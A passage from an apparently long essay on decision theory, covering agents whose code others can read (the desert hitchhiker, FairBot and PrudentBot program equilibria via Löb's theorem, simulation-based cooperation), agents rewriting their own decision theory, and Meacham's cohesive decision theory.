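        otherwise, the result is $0
```

The expression `agent("in the city")` appears twice. The driver runs it in the desert to make her forecast, and the traveller's computer runs it at the cash machine. If the code is deterministic and nobody changes it in between, both runs give the same answer. The last line therefore never applies, and no traveller gets a ride without paying.

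A CDT agent's code returns "refuse" for the input "in the city". The driver gets the same answer when she runs the code, so she leaves the traveller in the desert.

A policy-selecting agent can use this code:

```
agent(observation):
    work out outcome(policy) for every policy
    find the policy with the best result
    return the act that this policy assigns to the observation
```

Here a policy is a table that assigns an act to each observation. The agent passes each table to `outcome`, where the table replaces the agent's code both in the driver's forecast and at the cash machine. The table that assigns "pay" to "in the city" gives −$1,000, and the one that assigns "refuse" gives −$1,000,000. The agent therefore returns "pay" in both runs.

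The calculation finishes because looking up an entry in a table does not run the agent's code again. If the agent instead computed `outcome(agent)`, it would run the driver, which would run the agent, and so on forever.

Changing the driver changes which deals the agent honours.

| What the driver does | Result of a policy of paying | Result of a policy of refusing | What the agent does in the city |
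|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code for "in the city" and takes only payers | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pays |
| Runs the code, but takes everyone | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| Cannot read the code, and takes everyone | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuses |
| Cannot read the code, and tosses a fair coin | −$500,500 | −$500,000 | Refuses |
| Asks for a promise, and believes it | −$1,000 | $0 | Promises, then refuses |

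The agent pays only if the driver can read it and the rescue depends on what she reads. The driver in the last row learns how the agent responds when asked for a promise, but not whether it will pay once it is in the city. Its code can return "yes" when it is asked for a promise and still return "refuse" when it is in the city.

A policy-selecting agent is therefore less trustworthy than the word "binding" suggests. An agent with a fixed instruction to honour deals would pay all five drivers if she had made a deal with each of them. That would cost her $1,000 in cases where paying gains her nothing, but people who cannot read code could rely on her. A policy-selecting agent has to make her code readable to gain the same trust, and she often has good reason to. If she could show her code to the driver who tosses a coin, and he then took only agents who would pay, her expected loss would fall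 from $500,000 to $1,000.

### Programs that read each other

In the desert case, only the driver reads the other party's code, but in a prisoner's dilemma both players might be programs that read each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

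Submitting a program binds the player, who can't intervene once the game begins. The submitted program also has an ordinary causal effect on the other player's program, which reads it. Players who follow CDT can therefore cooperate in this game, although they would defect if they chose their moves directly.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and traces it to papers by Howard and McAfee that predate Tennenholtz's. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $1,000,000. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch.

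This equilibrium is fragile. Two CliqueBots that work in exactly the same way will defect against each other if their source code differs by even a comment or a variable name. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but she would have to choose them in advance.

Exact matching can also support very unequal deals. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reports that Tennenholtz proved that any outcome can be an equilibrium if the players choose their moves independently and each gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma with the million-dollar payoffs, each player can guarantee herself $1,000 by defecting. Suppose Ann's program always cooperates with Ben's, while Ben's cooperates with hers one time in ten. Ann gets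 $100,000 on average and Ben gets $1,000,900. If each program defects against anything except the expected partner, Ann cannot gain by submitting another program, because she would then get at most $1,000. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than $1,000 from a program that always defects, so readable code makes cooperation possible without determining which agreement the players reach.

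### How two FairBots cooperate

A less fragile program would base its move on how the other program behaves rather than on how its text is written. It could run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that do this will run each other forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this loop with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof instead of running the other program. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

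FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can also prove facts about programs, because a program's text can be encoded as a number. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet. They might both cooperate, each having proved that the other will, or both defect because neither finds a proof. We can determine which happens using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ mean "PA proves φ", where φ is any statement in the language of arithmetic.

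Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if □φ, then φ", then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if □φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway, even though the conditional only amounts to trusting PA's proofs.

Now let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. If □A, then B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does. Likewise, if □B, then A. PA can prove both facts by examining the code.
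2. So if □A and □B, then both A and B are true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves each of them separately.
4. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. PA proves step 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. PA proves that L is equivalent to "if □L, then φ". If PA proves L, then it also proves □L, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if □L, then □φ". We are assuming that PA proves "if □φ, then φ", so it also proves "if □L, then φ". That is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and therefore φ.

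The two FairBots cooperate because their rule makes cooperation depend on finding a proof and makes defection the default. A programmer could reverse the rule, so that the program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. The five steps still work with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

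Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different axioms. One could add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other the axiom that it is inconsistent, because both can still use the proof in plain PA. FairBot also forms a program equilibrium with its copy. Against FairBot, a player whose program defects gets at most $1,000, while a player whose program cooperates gets at most $1,000,000.

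*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a relative of FairBot whose reasoning is closer to an LDT agent's. This program searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. Two copies of it also cooperate in equilibrium.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although LDT recommends defecting against such an opponent. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove two things:

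- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the test about DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the assumption that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is PA with its consistency as an extra axiom. This lets it prove that FairBot and its own copy both defect against DefectBot. The circular argument that worked for two FairBots then shows that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. If it used PA for both tests,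 it could not cooperate with its copy.

The table shows what the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CliqueBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
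| PrudentBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Barasz and colleagues argue that readers who see FairBot's kindness to CooperateBot as a virtue are treating CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, an opponent that always cooperates, and cooperating in return would mean going out and spreading it. Few people would feel obliged to do so.

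PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program, DefectBot, to tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart. A proof that FairBot will cooperate with PrudentBot doesn't distinguish it from CooperateBot, which also provably cooperates. Barasz and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any program whose move depends only on what it can prove about the other program's move against it. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

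No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Another difficult opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot and FairBot get $1,000 against it while CooperateBot gets $1,000,000. Barasz and colleagues, who describe TrollBot, think PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one should expect to meet, since nobody has an obvious reason to write TrollBot, but they have no formal version of this argument.

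### Limited computation and simulation

FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs before it concludes that none shows its opponent will cooperate. A practical version would check only proofs up to some maximum length and defect if it found nothing. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and processing speed, and used it to show that such programs can still cooperate. But if the shortest suitable proof is longer than either program will check, both defect.

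Even with a generous limit, the other program may be too hard to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. Running such a network is much easier than proving theorems about it.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives a way to run the other program without getting stuck in an endless loop. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other one. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both copies always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, this takes 100 runs on average.

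Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. His version uses a simulation in place of the previous round, so it works even though the players meet only once.

The program has to take a small risk by cooperating with probability ε even against DefectBot. This costs it $10 on average if ε is 0.01 and the million-dollar payoffs apply. DefectBot earns $11,000 on average, far less than the $1,000,000 it could have earned by cooperating. In the dilemma with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, defecting against the program earns $1 + $2 × ε on average. This is less than the $2 from mutual cooperation if ε is less than one half, so cooperation remains an equilibrium.

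A proof-based FairBot can cooperate with Oesterheld's program, even though the two work differently. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program always cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld's program either cooperates straight away or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. The existence of the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists, provided that FairBot's axioms can describe programs that use chance. This compatibility matters because players who have never communicated are unlikely to submit the same design.

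Simulation also has drawbacks. Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that it can also take a long time to run. Oesterheld discusses both problems in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026).

With three players, the simple design may never finish. Each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the other two, so one run leads to 2 × (1 − ε) further runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the number of runs can grow without end. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* presents programs that do finish with more than two players. It also covers players with private information, who can disclose it on condition that the other players' programs respond suitably. Reading a player's program shows how it would respond to her private information,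 but does not by itself reveal that information.

### A learning agent and a predictor that reads its policy

The programs described so far have fixed rules, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from experience which acts bring the most reward. Standard methods assume that the environment reacts to what the agent does and not to its policy. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption. Bell and colleagues showed that in such problems many learning agents can settle only on policies that look best when they hold the predictor's response fixed, even if another policy would earn more.

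In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that evaluates policies directly. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when one cannot assign sensible probabilities to every possibility. It keeps a set of hypotheses, calculates each policy's expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to it, and adopts the policy with the highest result.

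In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α, where α is its accuracy. The agent's average reward is therefore:

$10 × (p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α) + $1 × (1 − p)

If α is 0.99, always taking one box earns $9.90 on average and always taking both earns $1.10. Taking one box is better whenever α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy both above and below this threshold.

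The result is more modest than the paper's title suggests. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It only had to calculate ordinary expected values. The agent took one box because it compared policies and included their effect on the forecast, and any other program that did the same would also have taken one box.

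The agent's method of updating may matter more for the hitchhiker. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value its policy would have had in them, so its later choices agree with the plan that looked best at the start. A traveller who updated this way could still take the desert into account at the cash machine. But Aryal and colleagues tested only single-step problems and leave multi-step decisions to future work.

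### What these designs assume

All of these designs assume that the other side can find out how the agent decides. In the infra-Bayesian experiment, the software passes the agent's policy directly to the predictor. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. In practice, a player might show one program and run another, so the driver would need some assurance that the code she reads is the code that will decide at the cash machine. They think that the way people read one another only slightly resembles reading code. Governments and corporations may be closer, but Barasz and colleagues do not think their results apply straightforwardly to these either.

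Programs that rely on proofs also need trustworthy axioms and must share enough of them. The FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent cooperates with ordinary FairBots, but a hostile programmer could exploit it with a program that cooperates only if PA proves that 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, that program always defects. The FairBot would still use its false axiom to "prove" that the program cooperates, and so would cooperate with it.

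Finally, nobody must be able to change the agent's code between the forecast and the act. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if a programmer could alter one of two identical agents after they were copied but before they played a prisoner's dilemma, CDT would correctly tell her to make it defect. The altered agent would get $1,001,000 if the other still cooperated. In the desert case, a traveller who can rewrite herself during the drive is no longer bound by the code that the driver read, so the driver must also forecast any rewriting.

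Suppose a builder adds a fixed instruction to honour deals to an agent that otherwise follows CDT, but leaves her free to edit her own code. Once she reaches the city, deleting the instruction would save her $1,000, so under CDT she should delete it. A policy-selecting agent rejects deletion for the same reason she rejects refusing to pay, which is that a driver who could foresee it would have left her in the desert. She therefore leaves her code alone and pays.

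## Would an agent choose to replace its own decision theory?

A CDT agent in the desert would add an instruction to her own code to pay the driver, but once in the city she would delete it. The program CDT recommends therefore depends on when she asks. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982. An agent who expects a series of decision problems can use her current decision theory to choose which theory to use for all of them. Skyrms called a theory self-recommending for a given series if an agent using it would choose to keep it.

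### Which theories pick themselves?

Meacham turns this idea into a precise test. A strategy is a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Meacham first identifies the strategies that describe how followers of the theory would behave, then uses the theory to rank all strategies, given the agent's present beliefs and goals. The theory is self-recommending from her standpoint if its followers' behaviour is among the strategies it ranks highest.

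No sensible theory passes the test from every standpoint. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would like to follow the strategy "always bet on heads", but only because her memory is poor. Another agent cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later, so she would prefer a strategy that keeps promoting happiness. A third agent is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar. Her best strategy is to go there and stay sober, but she expects to drink if she goes, so under her theory she should stay at home. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to keep their goals, update their beliefs by ordinary conditional probability, and almost certainly follow the theory.

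EDT fails even this restricted test. Before the predictor makes its forecast about the transparent boxes, an agent who follows EDT strongly prefers taking only box B to taking both, but once she can see inside them, she will always take both.

CDT fails in Satan's apple, where Eve accepts every piece and loses her place in Eden. If she took only the first hundred pieces, she would stay in Eden with nearly the whole apple. CDT ranks that strategy far above accepting every piece, which is what CDT agents do.

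An EDT agent can also want to rewrite herself when nobody is predicting anything. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives her one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. She later receives $1,000,000 if she drank the soda that produces the desire for chocolate, and $1,000 if she eats vanilla ice cream. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

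After drinking her soda, an agent who follows EDT values choosing chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before she drinks it, committing irrevocably to a flavour gives her no evidence about which soda she will get, so she values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000. She would therefore pay almost $1,000 to make herself eat vanilla. Like the smoking lesion, this case requires that she cannot detect her own desires.

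Yudkowsky does not think that wanting to change one's decision theory always reveals a fault in it. For example, a superintelligence might offer an agent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and threaten to kill her young daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. It reads her thoughts, so taking box A *in order to* save her daughter doesn't count. If she can rewrite herself to choose alphabetically, she should, whatever decision theory she starts with.

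Yudkowsky therefore considers only "decision-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how the agent decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor rewards predictable one-boxers whatever their reasons. A causal decision theorist may prefer a narrower class, in which outcomes depend only on acts the agent has actually performed. Yudkowsky grants that in that class no agent does better than a CDT agent and CDT agents never want to change their theory, so the choice of class already favours one side.

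The fact that an agent would choose to keep its own decision theory proves little by itself. An agent who always takes the first option in alphabetical order would choose her decision theory the same way, and she would keep her current one if, as Yudkowsky jokes, no theory comes before "alphabetical". A CDT agent who valued her way of thinking above any sum of money would also keep her theory.

### What would a CDT agent turn herself into?

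Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite her code today. She will face two Newcomb problems with the usual payoffs, each with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One predictor examined her and filled the boxes yesterday, and the other will do so tomorrow.

If she rewrites herself to take one box in tomorrow's problem, the rewrite will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. Rewriting is worth $990,000 and leaving her code alone is worth $11,000, so under CDT she should rewrite. In yesterday's problem, a rewrite could no longer affect what is in box B and would only cost her $1,000, so under CDT she should keep taking both boxes there.

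| | Forecast made yesterday | Forecast made tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who cannot rewrite herself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent who rewrites herself today | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT agent | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The rewritten agent averages only $11,000 in the first problem because the predictor could foresee yesterday what she would do today. The FDT agent averages $979,000 more without changing her decision theory.

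In 2010, Yudkowsky argued that a CDT agent who expected a Newcomb problem would prefer a version of her own code with an exception for that problem. He left open whether she might prefer some third program even more, and Soares and Fallenstein describe one. An agent who rewrites herself at time t should from then on do whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning at t. This rewrite also prepares her for problems she has not foreseen. She will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but badly in those that began earlier.

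A case about copying shows how sharply CDT's advice on self-modification can change with timing. An agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that she rewrite herself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get $1,000,000. If she misses this chance and gets another after the copying, CDT recommends that she leave her code alone, even though she still wants the same things. Her rewrite can no longer affect the copy, so it would only cost her $1,000.

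Whether a CDT agent would rewrite herself to take one box depends on when the predictor got its information, which may be long before it makes its prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) mentions a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends two-boxing from every standpoint after she is born, so she would never rewrite herself to take one box.

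Few people meet such a predictor, but Soares and Fallenstein think this limitation could be serious for an AI system, because anyone who has its original code can create a problem that began in its past. They imagine a researcher who can release a virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself to refuse before he decides, but he bases his forecast on a copy of its original code.

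A CDT system rejects the rewrite because changing itself now has no causal effect on what its old code implies. If it is certain the researcher will predict that it will pay, it expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so it would spend $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. A UDT system reasons that the version of itself in the researcher's forecast will make the same decision about the rewrite. It therefore accepts the rewrite, and the researcher never releases the virus.

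Two CDT agents with the same beliefs and goals can act differently if they rewrite themselves on different days. Suppose one does so on Monday and the other on Wednesday, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines both on Tuesday. The first will take one box and the second will take two. A causal decision theorist need not find this strange, because only the first agent chose her code early enough to influence the prediction.

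An FDT agent has no reason to rewrite herself for either Newcomb problem. If she supposes that her procedure outputs "switch to two-boxing", she also supposes that yesterday's predictor foresaw the switch. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, so far as they know, FDT agents never want to change their theory in fair problems, meaning those where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

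They have not proved this or defined fairness precisely. One obstacle is a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the game still seems rigged against the FDT agent.

An agent who follows a theory in the LDT family may still have reason to replace it. On the usual reading of TDT, an agent who expects Omega's coin toss will refuse to pay on tails if she leaves her code alone. She would gain $4,950 on average by changing it beforehand so that she pays.

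### Is it a fault to want a different theory later?

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT is inconsistent over time. On this view, an agent should bind herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the forecast, but should take both boxes if she reaches them unbound. These are different decisions, because only the earlier one can cause money to be put in the box.

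Joyce illustrates the position in a 1999 passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel has taken the $1,000, and Irene has refused it and become rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses. But she says that this is a wish to have had Irene's options, and that she was right to take the money given her own.

A causal decision theorist can also deny that the agent's preferences change. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to make him want something he did not already want. The agent in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout. Before the prediction, committing to one box costs her $1,000 but causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. Afterwards, choosing one box still costs her $1,000 but can no longer affect what the predictor adds.

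Yudkowsky replies that the time of the decision makes no difference to what the agent receives. People who commit in advance to taking one box find the million there, and so do people who predictably choose one box on the spot. The causal decision theorist answers that the first group caused the predictor to fill the box, while the second group's choice came too late to affect it. Yudkowsky compares this to a defence an EDT agent could give in the soda case. She could say that choosing vanilla is worse news after the soda than before it, although her winnings are the same either way. He thinks anyone who rejects her defence should reject the causal one too.

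The comparison challenges causal decision theorists who regard EDT's inconsistency as a defect. It doesn't refute them, because they can reply that a decision should depend on an act's causes and effects rather than its value as news. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument comes close to restating the original disagreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares count the inconsistency against CDT. A CDT agent would pay for a way to bind herself, and she must get the chance to do so before the predictor examines her. An FDT agent gets the same benefit for free and without advance warning.

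### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory in the Satan's apple case, and Meacham generalises their defence into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. By binding, Meacham means using an extra act, not strength of will.

The principle would excuse both of the standard theories' failures to recommend themselves. An EDT agent who can bind herself before she sees the transparent boxes will commit to taking only box B, and Eve, if she can bind herself, will commit to a finite number of pieces. Neither theory then ranks any other strategy above what its own followers do.

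It would also excuse CDT in a story by the philosopher Reed Richter, based on a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Under CDT, the more the man expects to go to one city, the more reason he has to prefer the other. In Richter's version, the man is tired, thirsty and an hour's walk from each city. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside when night falls in five hours.

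He walks towards Aleppo until he starts to believe Death is there, then turns back towards Damascus until he starts to believe Death is there instead, and so on. He spends four extra hours in the desert, although he could have foreseen this from the start. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it.

As it stands, the principle excuses too much. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out to Meacham that it would excuse even a rule that people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and *minimise* it if they cannot. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, goals and available acts, which would exclude Elga's rule.

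He rejects even the restricted principle, because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself, but she still gets a terrible result in the situation she is in.

Meacham draws a parallel with a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. The defence is that if the man could choose his city with a coin that Death cannot predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving, and CDT's advice would no longer be unstable. But he has no such coin in the original story. Omniscience would help him too, and nobody thinks we should overlook a theory's bad advice to people who lack it.

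Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that we should not count a bad result against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This would help the standard theories only if every alternative also led unbound agents to disaster. He constructs an alternative theory to show that some do not.

Binding cannot help a CDT agent in every case. If the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, nothing she does can cause it to fill the box. A CDT agent who can bind herself in any way will still take both boxes. She will usually leave with only $1,000, even though CDT is self-recommending from her standpoint, since no other strategy would cause her to get more.

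### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to act as she would initially have bound herself to act. She first calculates the cohesive expected utility of each strategy S:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over every way w the world might be. Here iu(w) is her initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is the probability she initially gave w on the supposition that she would follow S. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

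If "initially" means before the driver reads the hitchhiker's face, paying is the better strategy from that standpoint. She therefore pays at the cash machine, even if she never signed a contract or considered such a situation beforehand. Meacham contrasts this with proposals by the philosophers Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, which rely on plans or commitments the agent has already made.

MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must evaluate decision rules instead of single acts, and must stop conditioning on her observations. Cohesive decision theory does both.

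An obvious objection is that a sensible agent should act on her current beliefs, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that the theory does take account of what she has learned, because a strategy assigns acts to decision problems, and her current beliefs are part of each problem. For example, a strategy can include carrying an umbrella whenever she thinks rain is likely. Her initial beliefs determine only how she ranks strategies.

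A critic may still ask why that ranking should not use the agent's current beliefs. Meacham answers that assuming it is reasonable to maximise expected utility given one's current beliefs amounts to assuming the standard theory. He thinks we should judge the rules by whether they give the right answers in particular cases.

Meacham admits that some of cohesive decision theory's answers are uncomfortable. Its evidential version implies that an agent should leave $1,000 behind even when she can see that both boxes are full. It also implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink if she goes. The second result is worse as practical advice, because the theory ranks strategies as if she will stick to them, which makes it dangerous for someone who won't.

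The formula also requires a choice of initial beliefs. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but Meacham finds this arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Another candidate is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

The first formula gives initial goals the same authority, so an adult whose values had changed would still be serving her original ones. Meacham offers a second version that avoids this:

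CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w)

Here u(w) is her current utility for w. Each icᵢ is a set of initial probabilities she might have had, and cr(icᵢ) is how likely she now thinks it is that they were hers. This version depends only on her present beliefs and goals and the acts available to her. Meacham assumes theories of this kind when he defines self-recommendation, so he is cautious about applying the definition to the first version.

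Soares and Fallenstein describe Meacham's proposal as similar to UDT. Both rank whole policies before the agent observes anything, but they differ in how she supposes that she follows a policy. Meacham allows her to read ic(w : S) either causally or evidentially, while a UDT agent supposes different outputs of her decision procedure.

| | Cohesive, causal version | Cohesive, evidential version | UDT |
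|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a driver whose forecast her policy can still causally affect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperates with an exact twin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses a blackmailer who forecasts from her original code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smokes in the smoking lesion problem | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row assumes that her initial beliefs include the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Moving to an earlier standpoint does not help the causal version against a twin or a blackmailer with old code, because ignoring everything she has learned since birth gives an agent no causal influence over another copy of her code.

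Meacham also sketches a global version, in which an agent ranks plans that assign a strategy to every possible agent and then carries out her part of the top-ranked plan. He means this to let people coordinate, but it would not make two selfish strangers cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rank highest the plan in which she defects and the other cooperates, so both would defect.

Cohesive decision theory supports Meacham's case against the Binding Principle. Under it, Eve can stop after finitely many pieces and a traveller can pay the driver, both without any binding act. Defenders of the standard theories therefore cannot claim that disaster was unavoidable for agents like these. Meacham treats this as one consideration among several, and allows that a standard theory may still be the best one overall.

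### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Skyrms and Meacham test each theory by its own standard. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a single standard for all theories. He imagines an official who can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory would make them best off on average. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if the official made all of them follow d.

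Sjölander proves that if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their welfare only through the acts it recommends, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and his own theory, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any other. Personal decision theory tells each person to do what would be best for her in particular, whereas CDT, as he defines it, tells her to do what would be best on average for the population. If 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would not, everyone smokes under his version of CDT and 60% get the better result, while under personal decision theory everyone gets the better result. Many causal decision theorists would say that they already take such personal differences into account, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have had this in mind.

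The proof does not cover Newcomb's problem, where a theory can also affect people's winnings through the predictor's forecast. The score there is:

E(U(d)) = $1,000 × P(people take two boxes under d) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(the predictor expects two boxes under d))

CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast rises when the official imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher than EDT if Δ is less than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001.

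An accurate predictor can have any value of Δ. If he looks only at age, sex and education, imposing a new theory does not change his forecasts, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher. If he also observes eye movements and brain activity, which a person's theory may influence, his forecasts can change with the theory. If they remain 99% accurate whichever theory the official imposes, Δ is 0.98 and EDT scores $979,000 higher.

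Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they always recommend the same act. Every theory that always recommends one-boxing therefore gets the same score as EDT. This would include FDT and UDT where they recommend one-boxing, so the score cannot show which of these theories gives the right reason for it.

A theory that randomises can score slightly higher than all of them. For example, suppose that when someone takes two boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². The best value of p is then 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

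Causal decision theorists can accept these results, because the measure depends only on what the official's intervention would cause. An official who follows CDT should have schools teach one-boxing if Δ is above 0.001, just as a CDT agent should rewrite herself before an accurate predictor examines her. Neither has to agree that a pupil already facing the boxes should leave the $1,000 behind.

In Sjölander's model, the theory that the official imposes can influence the forecast, so he has to act before the predictor does. Suppose instead that he acts today, and that everyone faces two Newcomb problems, one with a forecast made yesterday and one with a forecast made tomorrow. People taught CDT get $1,000 more in the first problem, and people taught a one-boxing theory can get $979,000 more in the second. The official does best by teaching people to take two boxes in the first problem and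 one in the second, which is the rule a CDT agent would choose for herself.

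## If a policy was worth adopting, is it rational to follow it?

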